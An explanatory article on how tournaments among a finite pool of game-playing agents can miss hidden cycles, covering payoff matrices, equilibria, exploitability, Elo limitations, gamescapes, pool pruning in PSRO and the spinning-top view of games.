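# Hidden cycles: what testing agents against a finite set of opponents can and cannot show

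## What is measured when agents are tested against a fixed set of opponents?

Researchers usually compare programs that play chess, Go or poker by having them play one another. Any program that chooses actions in such a contest counts as an agent. Language models are now among them, and *Game Arena* (2026) rates them on games such as Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. An agent's score depends only on its results against the agents that took part, so it might have scored differently against other opponents.

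The choice of opponents matters completely in rock-paper-scissors, where paper looks unbeatable if nobody in the tournament plays scissors. It would hardly matter in a game where skill was a single quantity, like height, because the better of two agents would do better against any set of opponents. Most games lie somewhere between these extremes, and it takes a little game theory to work out where a game lies and how much its tournament results can show.

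### The payoff matrix

In a round-robin tournament, every agent plays every other agent many times. For each pair, the organiser calculates the fraction of games one agent won, counting a draw as half a win, and subtracts one half. The resulting table is called the payoff matrix. A positive entry means the agent in that row won more games than it lost against the agent in that column.

The matrix below covers Zen, an older commercial Go program, and two cut-down versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One version relies on AlphaGo's value network, a neural network that estimates who is winning, and the other on its policy network, which proposes moves. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) analysed match records in which the value network beat the policy network in 70 per cent of games, the policy network beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value network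 in 60 per cent.

| | Value network | Policy network | Zen | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.03 |
| Policy network | −0.2 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.10 |
| Zen | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.13 |

The matrix of results is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry reappears on the other side of the diagonal with its sign reversed. If φ(v, w) is the result of agent v against agent w, then φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). This holds because the game is zero-sum (one player's win is the other's loss) and symmetric (both players have the same options). Chess and Go are not symmetric, because one player has to move first, so Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, treat a match as two games, with each agent starting once. The diagonal entries are zero because an agent can expect to break even against a copy of itself.

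### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every position the player might face, such as "always play rock". A mixture is a probability distribution over strategies or agents. The player draws one for each match, for example by rolling a die to choose among rock, paper and scissors. A best response to an opponent is a strategy that scores as high as possible against that opponent. The best response to always-rock is always-paper, which loses to always-scissors.

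In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, or a mixture of strategies, and neither can gain by changing theirs alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, and a player who switches to anything else still breaks even on average. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, explains that people often regard equilibria as optimal in two-player zero-sum games because they guarantee the best possible result against the worst possible opponent. If such a game is symmetric, this guaranteed result, called the value of the game, is zero, so an equilibrium mixture for the whole game does not lose on average to any opponent.

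Exploitability measures how far an agent or mixture falls short of this guarantee. It is how much more than the value of the game a best response can win against that agent or mixture. Always-rock has an exploitability of 0.5, the maximum on this scale, because paper beats it every game. A player who mixes rock and paper equally has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the time and otherwise draws. The equal mixture of all three moves has an exploitability of zero.

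An agent can lose much less to a particular opponent than it would to a best response, the strategy that wins the most against it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, using a standard method of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The agent lost 0.72 chips a game to a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium. A best response would have won about 2.4 chips a game, slightly more than a best response wins against a player who acts at random. The equilibrium program was a strong opponent, but it played safely and did not target this agent's weaknesses.

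Exploitability measures how badly a player does in the worst case, but not how hard that worst case is to find. Timbers and colleagues give an example from chess, where a strong player who loses to one very clever line of play and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Measuring exploitability also takes a lot of computation, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game. This is barely feasible for the simplest widely played form of two-player Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170.

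### The pool and the full game

The pool is the set of agents that actually play one another. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) call a game in which players may choose only from such a set a restricted game, and they call it an empirical game when researchers estimate its payoffs from simulated play. The full game allows every strategy within the rules or, on a narrower reading, every agent that someone could build, such as every setting of a given neural network's weights.

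An empirical game differs from the full game partly because its payoffs are estimated from a limited number of matches. This is the lesser problem, since more matches shrink the error. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) gives a bound on this error for three versions of AlphaGo that had played between 63 and 133 games per pair. With a probability of at least 0.78, all the estimated win rates were within 0.15 of the true ones. Ten times as many games would have tightened that bound considerably, but would have provided no information about a fourth program.

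The strategies left out are the greater problem. Czarnecki and colleagues found that even tic-tac-toe, a game on nine squares, has more than 10^567 behaviourally distinct pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomness that choose differently in some position they can actually reach. That total comes from multiplying about 10^124 ways of playing first by about 10^443 ways of playing second. Strategies that behave differently can still produce the same results, so the full payoff matrix may have fewer distinct rows. In their experiments, the same researchers sampled about 2,000 strategies per game.

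The meaning of every notion defined above depends on the set of strategies it ranges over. An equilibrium of a restricted game, for example, is a safe choice only against the agents in that game. The game restricted to the three Go programs has a Nash equilibrium that plays the value network with probability 0.625, Zen with 0.25 and the policy network with 0.125. The policy network has the smallest share even though it has the best average in the table. None of the three programs beats this mixture. But the complete AlphaGo, which combines both networks with simulated playouts, beats each of the three and therefore any mixture of them. Once it is added to the pool, the equilibrium is to play it every time.

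Exploitability does not have this limitation, because its best response comes from the full game. Population exploitability extends the measure from a single agent to a pool, and is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool's agents can reach.

### Transitive and cyclic results

Results are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A single ranking then agrees with every result. In a cycle, each agent beats the next and the last beats the first, so no ranking can agree with all the results. The three Go programs form a cycle because the value network beats the policy network, which beats Zen, which beats the value network.

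Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use "transitive" in a stricter sense. In their definition every agent v has a rating f(v), and each result is a difference of ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In such a game, the choice of opponent does not matter, because an agent that improves against one opponent improves by the same amount against all of them.

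The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, turns rating differences into probabilities. If r(i) and r(j) are the ratings of two players, the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i))/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points gives a win probability of about 0.91. After each game, the system subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, multiplies the difference by a constant such as 16 or 32, and adds the result to the player's rating. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), Elo ratings are widely used, including for language models in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The system fails in rock-paper-scissors because all three moves receive the same rating, as Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2018, and it therefore gives even odds for pairings whose winner is certain.

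Elo ratings can also fail when there is no cycle. *The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) describes three competitors of whom A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.99, and A beats C with probability 0.51. The order is consistent, but Elo ratings that match the first two probabilities would give A about a 0.9999 probability of beating C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that the ranking can also be wrong. If A beats both B and C 55 per cent of the time, and B beats C 95 per cent of the time, A is favoured against both opponents. But after equal numbers of games, Elo ranks B above A because B has the higher average win rate.

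At the other extreme from a game of pure ratings stands the purely cyclic game, in which every agent's results average to zero:

∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every agent v

In a finite pool, the integral is the average of a row. Each agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others, so no two agents can be distinguished by their averages.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that, given some technical conditions and a probability distribution over the agents, every symmetric zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A version for finite tables goes back to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). To prove the result, let each agent's rating be its average result, f(v) = ∫ φ(v, w) dw, and subtract f(v) − f(w) from every φ(v, w). For each agent v, the remainder averages to f(v) − f(v) plus the mean of all ratings. That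 mean is zero because every win is another agent's loss, so the remainder is cyclic.

For the Go programs, the ratings are the row averages in the table above, and the split is shown below. Three entries are enough because antisymmetry determines the rest.

| Pairing | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Policy network against Zen | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
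| Zen against value network | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.27 |

The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors with smaller payoffs, and it accounts for about 71 per cent of the sum of the squared results. The transitive part alone gives the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Strang and colleagues make the same kind of split using the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the transitive part corresponds exactly to the Elo model. The policy network's perfect score against Zen would be infinite on that scale.

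The split depends on both the results and the set of agents one averages over. If the set contains three copies of the policy network instead of one, the value network's average rises to 0.10 and the policy network's falls to 0.06. This reverses their order, although no result between any two programs has changed. If Zen is left out, the remaining two agents receive ratings of +0.1 and −0.1, which fit their one result perfectly. The cyclic part is then zero, although Go itself is exactly as cyclic as before.

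A cyclic part does not prove that a cycle exists, either. The trio with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51 has a cyclic part of 0.32 in each pairing, larger than that of the Go programs, but it has no cycle. The cyclic part measures whatever the ratings fail to explain, which may include unevenness in the size of the wins.

### Gamescapes and the question of 2019

Averages discard the information about who beat whom. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore keep each agent's whole row and treat its entries as the coordinates of a point. A mixture of agents corresponds to the same mixture of their points, and all these mixtures together make up the empirical gamescape. For a pool P of n agents with rows a₁, …, aₙ, it is the set

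G(P) = { p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ : every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1 }

The shape is a triangle for rock, paper and scissors, and a line segment for a game of pure ratings. Adding a second copy of scissors changes the averages but leaves an equivalent triangle, which is a good reason to prefer the shape to the averages. The shape also shows the equilibria of the restricted game, which are the mixtures whose points have no negative coordinate.

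The functional gamescape is the corresponding object for the full game. Let W be the set of all possible agents, and for each agent w let φ_w be the function that assigns to any agent its result against w. Apart from a reversal of sign, φ_w is a row of the payoff matrix with an entry for every agent that could exist. The functional gamescape is the set of all mixtures of these functions:

G(φ) = hull { φ_w : w ∈ W }

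where "hull" stands for the set of all mixtures. Nobody can compute it for an interesting game, so researchers work with the empirical gamescape in its place.

Balduzzi and colleagues argued in 2019 that the empirical gamescape reveals very little about the functional one unless one assumes something about the structure of φ. An agent is dominated if some other agent or mixture does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. A tournament can establish this only for the opponents in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues wrote that "it is always possible" that an agent which appears to be dominated belongs to a hidden cycle, meaning a cycle with at least one member missing from the pool.

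They likened the gap to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner finds out what an action is worth only by trying it. They suggested exploring by training new agents against randomised distributions over opponents, which "would eventually find them all", meaning all the dimensions of the game that the pool has missed. The suggestion is one sentence long and has no theorem to support it, and the paper doesn't specify which distributions would work or how long this would take.

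## How can an agent that loses to everyone in the pool still be part of a cycle?

Each member of a cycle beats one agent and loses to another. If the pool contains the agent it loses to but not the agent it beats, the tournament records only the loss. The smallest example is a pool of only rock and paper, without the scissors that rock would beat. Balduzzi and colleagues mentioned this example in 2019 when they described the problem.

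### A pool of rock and paper

Rock loses every game to paper, so the payoff matrix is as follows.

| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 |

In a pool of only rock and paper, paper scores 0.5 more than rock against either opponent, and the equilibrium is to play paper every time. An organiser who didn't know the rules would see no reason to keep rock. But once scissors joins the pool, the three form a cycle, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

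| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Rock still loses to paper, but it is the only agent that beats scissors, so its share of the equilibrium rises from zero to a third.

The empirical gamescape changes from a line segment between the points (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0) with two agents to a triangle with three. One might try to predict this change from the rank of the payoff matrix, which is the largest number of rows one can choose so that none can be obtained by scaling and adding the others. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the dimension of the gamescape as an indicator of a game's complexity, and they show that a gamescape fits into a number of dimensions equal to the rank of the matrix.

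But the rank is 2 in both tables. The two rows of the smaller matrix are independent, and in the larger one the scissors row is minus the sum of the other two. The rank of an antisymmetric matrix is always even, and any two agents that don't tie make it at least 2. A game of pure ratings also has rank 2, however many agents play, unless all the ratings are equal. A rank of 2 can therefore come from a complete ranking, a complete cycle or a cycle with a missing member.

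### A worked example with four agents

The next example uses invented numbers, and unlike with scissors, nobody knows what is missing. A beats both B and D by 0.2, which means that it wins 70 per cent of those games, and B beats D by 0.1.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

The order A, B, D agrees with every result. D loses to both A and B. It does as well as B against A, and worse than B against the other two opponents, B and D. A does better than B or D against all three opponents, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A.

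Now someone builds E, which beats A by 0.3, loses to D by 0.3 and ties with B.

| | A | B | D | E | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.025 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.025 |
| D | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| E | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A beats D, D beats E, and E beats A. This cycle was hidden while E was missing from the pool. E's average is no better than D's, so it isn't an especially strong agent. Its developer might have trained it against A alone, so that it exploits a weakness in A that D doesn't have.

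In a cycle of three, the equilibrium weight of each agent is proportional to the margin between the other two. That gives A a weight proportional to 0.3 (the margin between D and E), D also 0.3 (between E and A), and E 0.2 (between A and D). Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives A 3/8, D 3/8 and E 1/4, with nothing for B. The results of this mixture against each agent are:

- against A: 3/8 × 0 + 3/8 × (−0.2) + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0
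- against B: 3/8 × 0.2 + 3/8 × (−0.1) + 1/4 × 0 = 0.0375
- against D: 3/8 × 0.2 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × (−0.3) = 0
- against E: 3/8 × (−0.3) + 3/8 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0 = 0

This mixture loses to nobody, so it is an equilibrium. It is also the only one, because any mixture that includes B would lose to it, and without B only these weights avoid a loss. D came last in the original pool and now has as large a share as A, which came first. The rank of the matrix rises from 2 to 4 in this example, but only after E's results are added.

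B is also part of a cycle, a longer one in which A beats B, B beats D, D beats E, and E beats A. But B's equilibrium weight is zero, and a player who chooses between A and D by tossing a coin does at least as well as B against every agent in the table.

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Half A, half D | −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0 |

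No single agent dominates B. Each of the others does worse than B against at least one opponent: A against E, D against B, and E against D. Anyone who compared B only with individual agents would therefore miss that it is dominated. B still belongs to a cycle, so finding the cycle is not enough to show that an agent is worth playing.

### What "dominated" can mean

Someone who calls D dominated based on the first three-agent table could mean that D lost to every other agent in the pool, that it is dominated when only opponents in the pool count, or that it is dominated in the full game, where every opponent the rules allow counts.

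An agent that loses to everyone else in the pool is always dominated in the pool, provided that mixtures count. It is dominated by any equilibrium mixture of the pool without it. That mixture at least breaks even against each of the other agents, while the losing agent loses to them all. The mixture also beats the losing agent, which can only tie with a copy of itself. Sometimes only a mixture dominates the losing agent. For example, suppose an agent loses by 0.1 to each of rock, paper and scissors, and each of these moves loses by 0.5 to another. No single move dominates the agent, because each does worse than the agent against the move that beats it. The equal mixture of all three dominates the agent, because it breaks even against each move and beats the agent by 0.1.

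The converse fails, since B beats D in the original pool although A dominates it there.

One agent can dominate another in the pool but not in the full game, as E shows. An agent can also be dominated in the full game when nothing in the pool dominates it. For example, always-paper dominates, in the full game, a player who always chooses paper but resigns one game in ten. If the pool contains only the player who resigns, rock and scissors, nothing in it dominates that player, because no other agent there beats rock.

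The claim that A dominates D in the full game covers all opponents, so a single opponent can refute it. E refutes it, because D beats E by 0.3 and A loses to E by 0.3. E also rules out every mixture of A and B as a dominator, since B only ties with E and no mixture of the two can do better than that. But E doesn't prove that D is undominated in the full game, because somebody might still build an improved D that does better than the present one against every opponent, including E.

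Domination is strict if the dominator does better against every opponent. Pearce proved in 1984 that, in games with finitely many strategies, some mixture strictly dominates a strategy if and only if the strategy is not a best response to any belief about what the opponents will do. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* extends this theorem to compact sets of strategies, such as the settings of a neural network whose weights lie within fixed bounds. No mixture of opponents from the pool of A, B and D makes D the best choice, but in the larger pool D is the best choice against E.

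The theorem doesn't cover weaker forms of domination. Against an opponent who plays D three-quarters of the time and E the rest, B scores 0.075, the same as A and D and more than E. B is therefore a best response to that opponent, so no mixture strictly dominates it, even though the even mixture of A and D dominates it in the weaker sense.

Knowing how an agent was made can therefore be more informative than knowing its results. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) applies this idea to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods that enlarge a pool by repeatedly adding best responses to mixtures of it. The paper concerns games with so many players that each responds to the behaviour of the crowd, but the argument also applies here. An exact best response can never be strictly dominated, so only the agents the pool started with could be, and the paper suggests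 discarding those after the first step. Suppose that D were an exact best response to E and that E later dropped out of the pool. D would be strictly dominated in the table for A, B and D, but anyone who knew how D was made would know that it isn't strictly dominated once E is included. Reinforcement learning usually returns only an approximate best response, which can be strictly dominated.

### Identical and indistinguishable agents

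Two agents may also look like duplicates when they aren't. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues define two agents v and v′ as behaviourally identical if

φ(v, w) = φ(v′, w) for every w in W

where W is the set of all possible agents. If the equation holds for every w in the pool P, the agents are only empirically indistinguishable. Suppose that D′ is a copy of D that plays one opening badly, and that of all the agents only E ever uses this opening. D and D′ have the same results against A, B and D, and they tie with each other. An organiser who kept one of them at random would have an even chance of throwing away the agent that beats E.

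The paper's main text calls an agent redundant if it behaves identically to a mixture of other agents, and states that redundant agents leave the empirical gamescape unchanged. The appendix tries to prove this under the weaker condition that the agent is indistinguishable from such a mixture. That condition is enough for a single added agent, because the empirical gamescape contains no information about anyone outside the pool. With two added agents, the proof also needs their results against each other to match those of the mixtures, which the definition doesn't ensure. Both could tie with everyone in the pool, and so be indistinguishable from a pool agent that does the same, while one of them always beat the other.

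Whether the gamescape changes depends on the pool. In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) object to describing strategies by their payoff rows, because different strategies can have the same row and the gamescape depends on which opponents supply the columns. They proved that a larger gamescape does not guarantee lower population exploitability. Expanding the set of available strategies, with mixtures counted as strategies, guarantees that population exploitability won't rise.

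Surprisingly few opponents are needed to tell a given group of agents apart. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, De Jong and Pollack separate the agents being compared from the evaluators that test them. An evaluator makes a distinction between two agents if one scores higher than the other against it. De Jong and Pollack call a set of evaluators complete if it reveals every distinction that any possible evaluator could make. There are fewer than n² ordered pairs among n agents, and one evaluator is enough for each pair, so a complete set needs at most n² evaluators.

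There are six possible distinctions among A, B and D. The original pool reveals three: A can do better than B, A can do better than D, and B can do better than D. Adding E reveals the other three, because D does best against it, followed by B and then A. The set is then complete, but only for comparisons between single agents. Another new opponent, against which B did better than both A and D, would still overturn B's domination by their mixture. A bound on the number of evaluators also doesn't help find them, and finding them is the hard part for a hidden cycle.

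### What a pool loses when weak agents are removed

Researchers remove agents because evaluating a large pool takes many games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-player game in which each player has ten strategies and every combination of strategies requires 1,000 games. Updating the payoff table after all four players add their tenth strategy takes about 3.4 million games, whereas training a new best response usually takes about 10,000.

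Removing agents is sometimes harmless. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) describes how to shrink a payoff table before solving it, by merging repeated strategies and dropping strictly dominated ones. Neither step changes the solution, and the dropped agents can be restored when a new agent is added. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) goes further and describes how to stop simulating a strategy once the estimates are good enough to show that another dominates it. This is sound because the game's list of strategies is complete from the start, so no new strategy like E can be added later.

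Permanently removing an agent is risky while the pool is still growing. Suppose the organiser deletes D from the pool of A, B and D. The equilibrium is still to play A every time, so the deletion seems harmless. Then E arrives, beats A and ties with B. Nothing left in the pool beats E, although D would have won 80 per cent of its games against it. E also dominates B now, because B did better than E only against D. If the organiser deletes B for that reason and then A, which loses to E, only E remains.

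Deleting B would also do harm. The pool of A, B and E has many equilibria, with up to 60 per cent of the weight on B. The equilibrium with the most weight on B would lose to D by 0.06, while E alone loses to D by 0.3. An agent that is dominated, but not strictly, may therefore help protect against an opponent outside the pool.

Suppose the full game consists of A, B, D and E, and E has not yet joined the pool. Population exploitability can measure the effect of removing D. With A, B and D available, the safest mixture (5/8 A and 3/8 D) loses by at most 0.075 to any of the four agents. Without D, the safest mixture (2/5 A and 3/5 B) can lose by 0.12. The pool's payoff table does not show this difference. Yao and colleagues showed that adding strategies can never raise population exploitability, so deleting them can never lower it.

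Researchers in coevolution, where populations of candidate programs evolve by competing with one another, have long called this problem forgetting. Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, describe it as the loss of traits "only to be needed later". They propose a memory that stores useful strategies as a mixture, whose quality steadily approaches that of an equilibrium. The memory's capacity limits how well it can handle cycles.

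Liu and colleagues limit their pool to a fixed number of agents, usually 30, and remove one whenever a new one would exceed the limit. To choose which one, they compute the equilibrium of the pool and set aside every agent with a positive weight in it. They repeat this with the remaining agents until none are left, then remove the agent with the smallest weight in the last group. They don't simply remove the agent with the lowest average, because that agent might be the one that counters a dominant strategy. With A, B, D and E in the table, their rule removes B and keeps D, but with only A, B and D, it removes D. Whether D stays therefore depends on whether E is added before or after the pool is full.

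In their experiments with Leduc poker, removing agents at random gave significantly worse results than this rule, and the researchers attribute the difference to the loss of critical strategies. A limit of 5 agents also did substantially worse than a limit of 30. But their method did better with a limit than without one, because when every agent remains in use as a training opponent, training time is spread over too many of them and the new agent is poorly prepared for each.

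Their appendix offers a proof that PSRO with a bounded pool converges if it removes only agents with zero weight in the current equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample when the pool has room for two agents. The pool starts with rock and adds its best response, paper. The equilibrium is now all paper, so rock has zero weight and the rule removes it. Scissors, the best response to paper, then displaces paper in the same way, and the best response to scissors is rock, so the pool cycles forever. The proof relies on the sum of the players' equilibrium payoffs never decreasing, but in a zero-sum game this sum is always zero, so it can't measure progress.

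### When no cycle is possible

An agent that nothing beats cannot belong to a cycle, because every member of a cycle loses to another member. Nothing beats perfect play at tic-tac-toe, or an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so neither can be part of a cycle. This holds however many cycles the rest of the game contains. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a large class of games, including chess and Go, contains extremely long cycles.

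An agent that could never beat any opponent can't be part of a cycle. A chess program that resigns on its first move loses to everyone in the pool, and it would lose to any new opponent too, unless that opponent resigned just as early. Balduzzi and colleagues' remark that an apparently dominated agent may always be part of a hidden cycle therefore applies when the agent's results are all we know about it.

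In both cases the proof comes from the rules of the game or from the agent's own strategy, and match records cannot replace it. A won 70 per cent of its games against each opponent in the original pool, but beating a hundred more agents would not have changed its result against E. Showing that A belonged to no cycle would have required computing an exact best response to A in the full game and finding that this response did no better than break even against A.

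## How common are such cycles in real games?

If every strategy the rules allow counts as an agent, most games that last more than a few moves contain cycles, and there is a proof of this for a large class of them. But most of those strategies play too absurdly for anyone to enter them in a tournament. It is harder to say how often cycles occur among agents that try to win, because the studies that count these cycles rely on samples of agents and noisy results.

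### A proof that uses moves as signals

Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Their theorem states that for any antisymmetric table of wins, losses and ties among 2^n strategies (with 2^n rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains strategies that produce exactly those results against one another.

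The proof constructs the strategies by giving each one a number, written in binary. Each strategy's opening moves encode its own number, and it reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both players then look up the pair in the table to find who is supposed to win, and follow a prearranged sequence of moves that leads to that result.

The table can be a complete ranking in which each strategy beats all the earlier ones, except that the last loses to the first. That one exception creates a cycle through all 2^n strategies. The results among A, B, D and E in the invented example above need only two bits, although the strategies in the proof win or lose outright instead of by small margins.

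Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, so it contains every possible pattern of results among 47 strategies. The researchers calculated the 5.58 bits with an algorithm that deletes every position from which a win or a loss is no longer possible and works backwards through the rest. Choosing among k moves sends log₂ k bits, but some of those moves may lead to positions where few more bits can be sent. At each position, the algorithm therefore looks for the set of moves that guarantees the most bits in total.

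Go has far too many positions for this, so the researchers calculate a lower bound. They reserve 180 points of the 19 × 19 board for each player and leave the centre empty. A player can fill its 180 points in 180! different orders, so the choice of order can send log₂(180!) bits, or about 1,094. Black then either resigns or plays in the centre and wins, depending on the table. The paper rounds this down to 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of 2^1000 strategies, or about 10^301. For ten-minute matches of StarCraft, Dota or Quake, the bound is 36,000 bits, because a player can send one bit with each of 60 tiny movements a second.

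The theorem gives only a minimum. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cycle, but it is 0-bit communicative because its only move decides the result. The researchers also invented a small game in which players flip a bit or guess its value. The three-step version is 2-bit communicative, which guarantees a cycle of four strategies, but its 161 strategies form more than 140 cycles.

### An agent that loses on purpose

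The winner in this construction needs no skill, because the loser cooperates. This suggests an easy way to build a hidden cycle around almost any tournament result. The argument below goes beyond the theorem and depends on several conditions.

Suppose A beats B and some strategy S beats A. Let C be an agent that copies S until the opponent makes a move that A would not have made, and then resigns. C never resigns against A, so it wins as often as S would. C resigns against B as soon as B plays differently from A. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

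*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) notes that the complete version of the Go program AlphaGo beats Zen, and that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, beats AlphaGo. A copy of AlphaGo Zero that resigned whenever its opponent stopped playing like AlphaGo would still beat AlphaGo but lose to Zen, which would complete a cycle.

The argument needs the following conditions:

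- Something must beat A, which rules out perfect play.
- C's builder must be able to predict A's moves, and B must depart from them before S has already won.
- If A or B chooses moves at random, C will sometimes mistake one for the other. It must still identify them often enough to win most of its games against A and lose most of its games against B.
- C must be able to lose. Resigning takes care of this in Go and chess, but in a game without resignation, C could fail to lose to a B that was also trying to lose.

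When these conditions hold, A does not dominate B in the full game, because B does better than A against C. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an apparently dominated agent may belong to a hidden cycle. They are right in this case, but for a rather uninteresting reason, and the existence of C does not justify keeping B. If S also beats B, then S does as well as C against A and better than C against B. S also beats C, because C resigns once S plays a move that A would not have played. With S in the pool, the equilibrium is therefore to play S every time.

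Czarnecki and colleagues also expect training methods to fail if they ask agents to form cycles, for example by losing to certain opponents, because there are too many ways to lose that teach other agents nothing. A more useful question, which the theorem doesn't answer, is therefore whether cycles form among competent opponents, meaning those that try to win every game and reliably beat weak players.

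### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy share a shape like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width at a given height represents how much cyclic play there is among strategies of that strength. The top is widest somewhere in the middle and narrow at both ends.

The researchers give two reasons to expect this. People enjoy games in which practice lets them beat less experienced players, which requires a strong transitive part. People also enjoy a variety of styles that counter one another, and the researchers think these differences matter less as players improve. The bottom is narrow because only a few strategies lose to nearly everything.

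The researchers measure the width with Nash clustering, which sets aside the agents in the pool's equilibrium, then repeats this with the agents that remain. Liu and colleagues also set aside the agents in the equilibrium when they choose an agent to drop. Each group set aside is a cluster, and the first is the strongest. If there are several equilibria, the researchers use the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. A large cluster is meant to indicate a lot of cyclic play at that level.

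In the pool of A, B and D, the Nash clusters are {A}, {B} and {D}, which looks like a complete ranking. Adding E changes the clusters to {A, D, E} and {B}, which moves D from the last cluster to the first. Nash clusters therefore depend on the pool, just as averages and equilibria do.

The clusters form a loose ranking. The researchers proved that some mixture of agents from a stronger cluster at least breaks even against every agent in a weaker cluster, although individual agents can still lose to members of weaker clusters.

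Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycles. If five agents always draw with one another, the most even equilibrium among them gives each a fifth of the weight, and they form a cluster of five without any cycle. This matters most among strong players of games like tic-tac-toe, who usually draw.

### How large a pool must be to keep improving

Suppose a training method keeps a pool of agents of fixed size. At each step, it finds an agent that beats every agent in the pool and replaces the oldest member with it. This method, a form of fictitious play with a fixed memory, can cycle if the pool is too small. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool with room for one move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If the pool has room for all three, the process stops, because no move beats all of them.

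Czarnecki and colleagues analyse an idealised game divided into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From bottom to top, the layers grow and then shrink. A new agent that beats the whole pool must come from the highest layer represented in the pool or from a layer above it. If the pool has room for every member of that layer, it eventually contains them all, and the next agent to beat the whole pool must come from a higher layer.

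A pool that has climbed past the widest layer therefore needs only as many places as its strongest layer has members, and this number falls as play improves. A pool below the widest layer needs enough places for that layer. The formal statement allows the new agent to replace any member, but the guarantee depends on which one it replaces. If each new agent replaced the previous newcomer, even a large pool could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

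Real games are not divided so neatly, and a second result uses Nash clusters instead. If a pool contains an entire cluster, any agent that beats every member of the pool belongs to a stronger cluster. It can't come from a weaker one, because some mixture of agents from the pool's cluster would then at least break even against it, and an agent that beats every member also beats every mixture of them. It can't come from the same cluster either, because it would then be in the pool and have to beat itself.

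These results explain why training against a varied pool helps, but a developer can't use them to determine when the pool is large enough. The researchers point out that measuring the widest layer would require going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game. Nash clusters have the same problem, because the theorem refers to clusters of the full game. Covering a cluster of the agents built so far doesn't guarantee that the pool is large enough, as E shows.

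### Tests on nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning top in nine games. Eight are small enough for ordinary search programs: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 × 3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The ninth is StarCraft II.

For each small game, the researchers created 2,000 agents from two kinds of search program. Most look ahead zero to nine moves. If that doesn't reach the end of the game, some play at random and others treat the unfinished lines as draws. The remaining 150 run 10 to 1,000 simulated games before each move. Each setting comes in 50 versions with different random seeds. After the researchers removed agents with identical results, about 1,000 per game remained on average.

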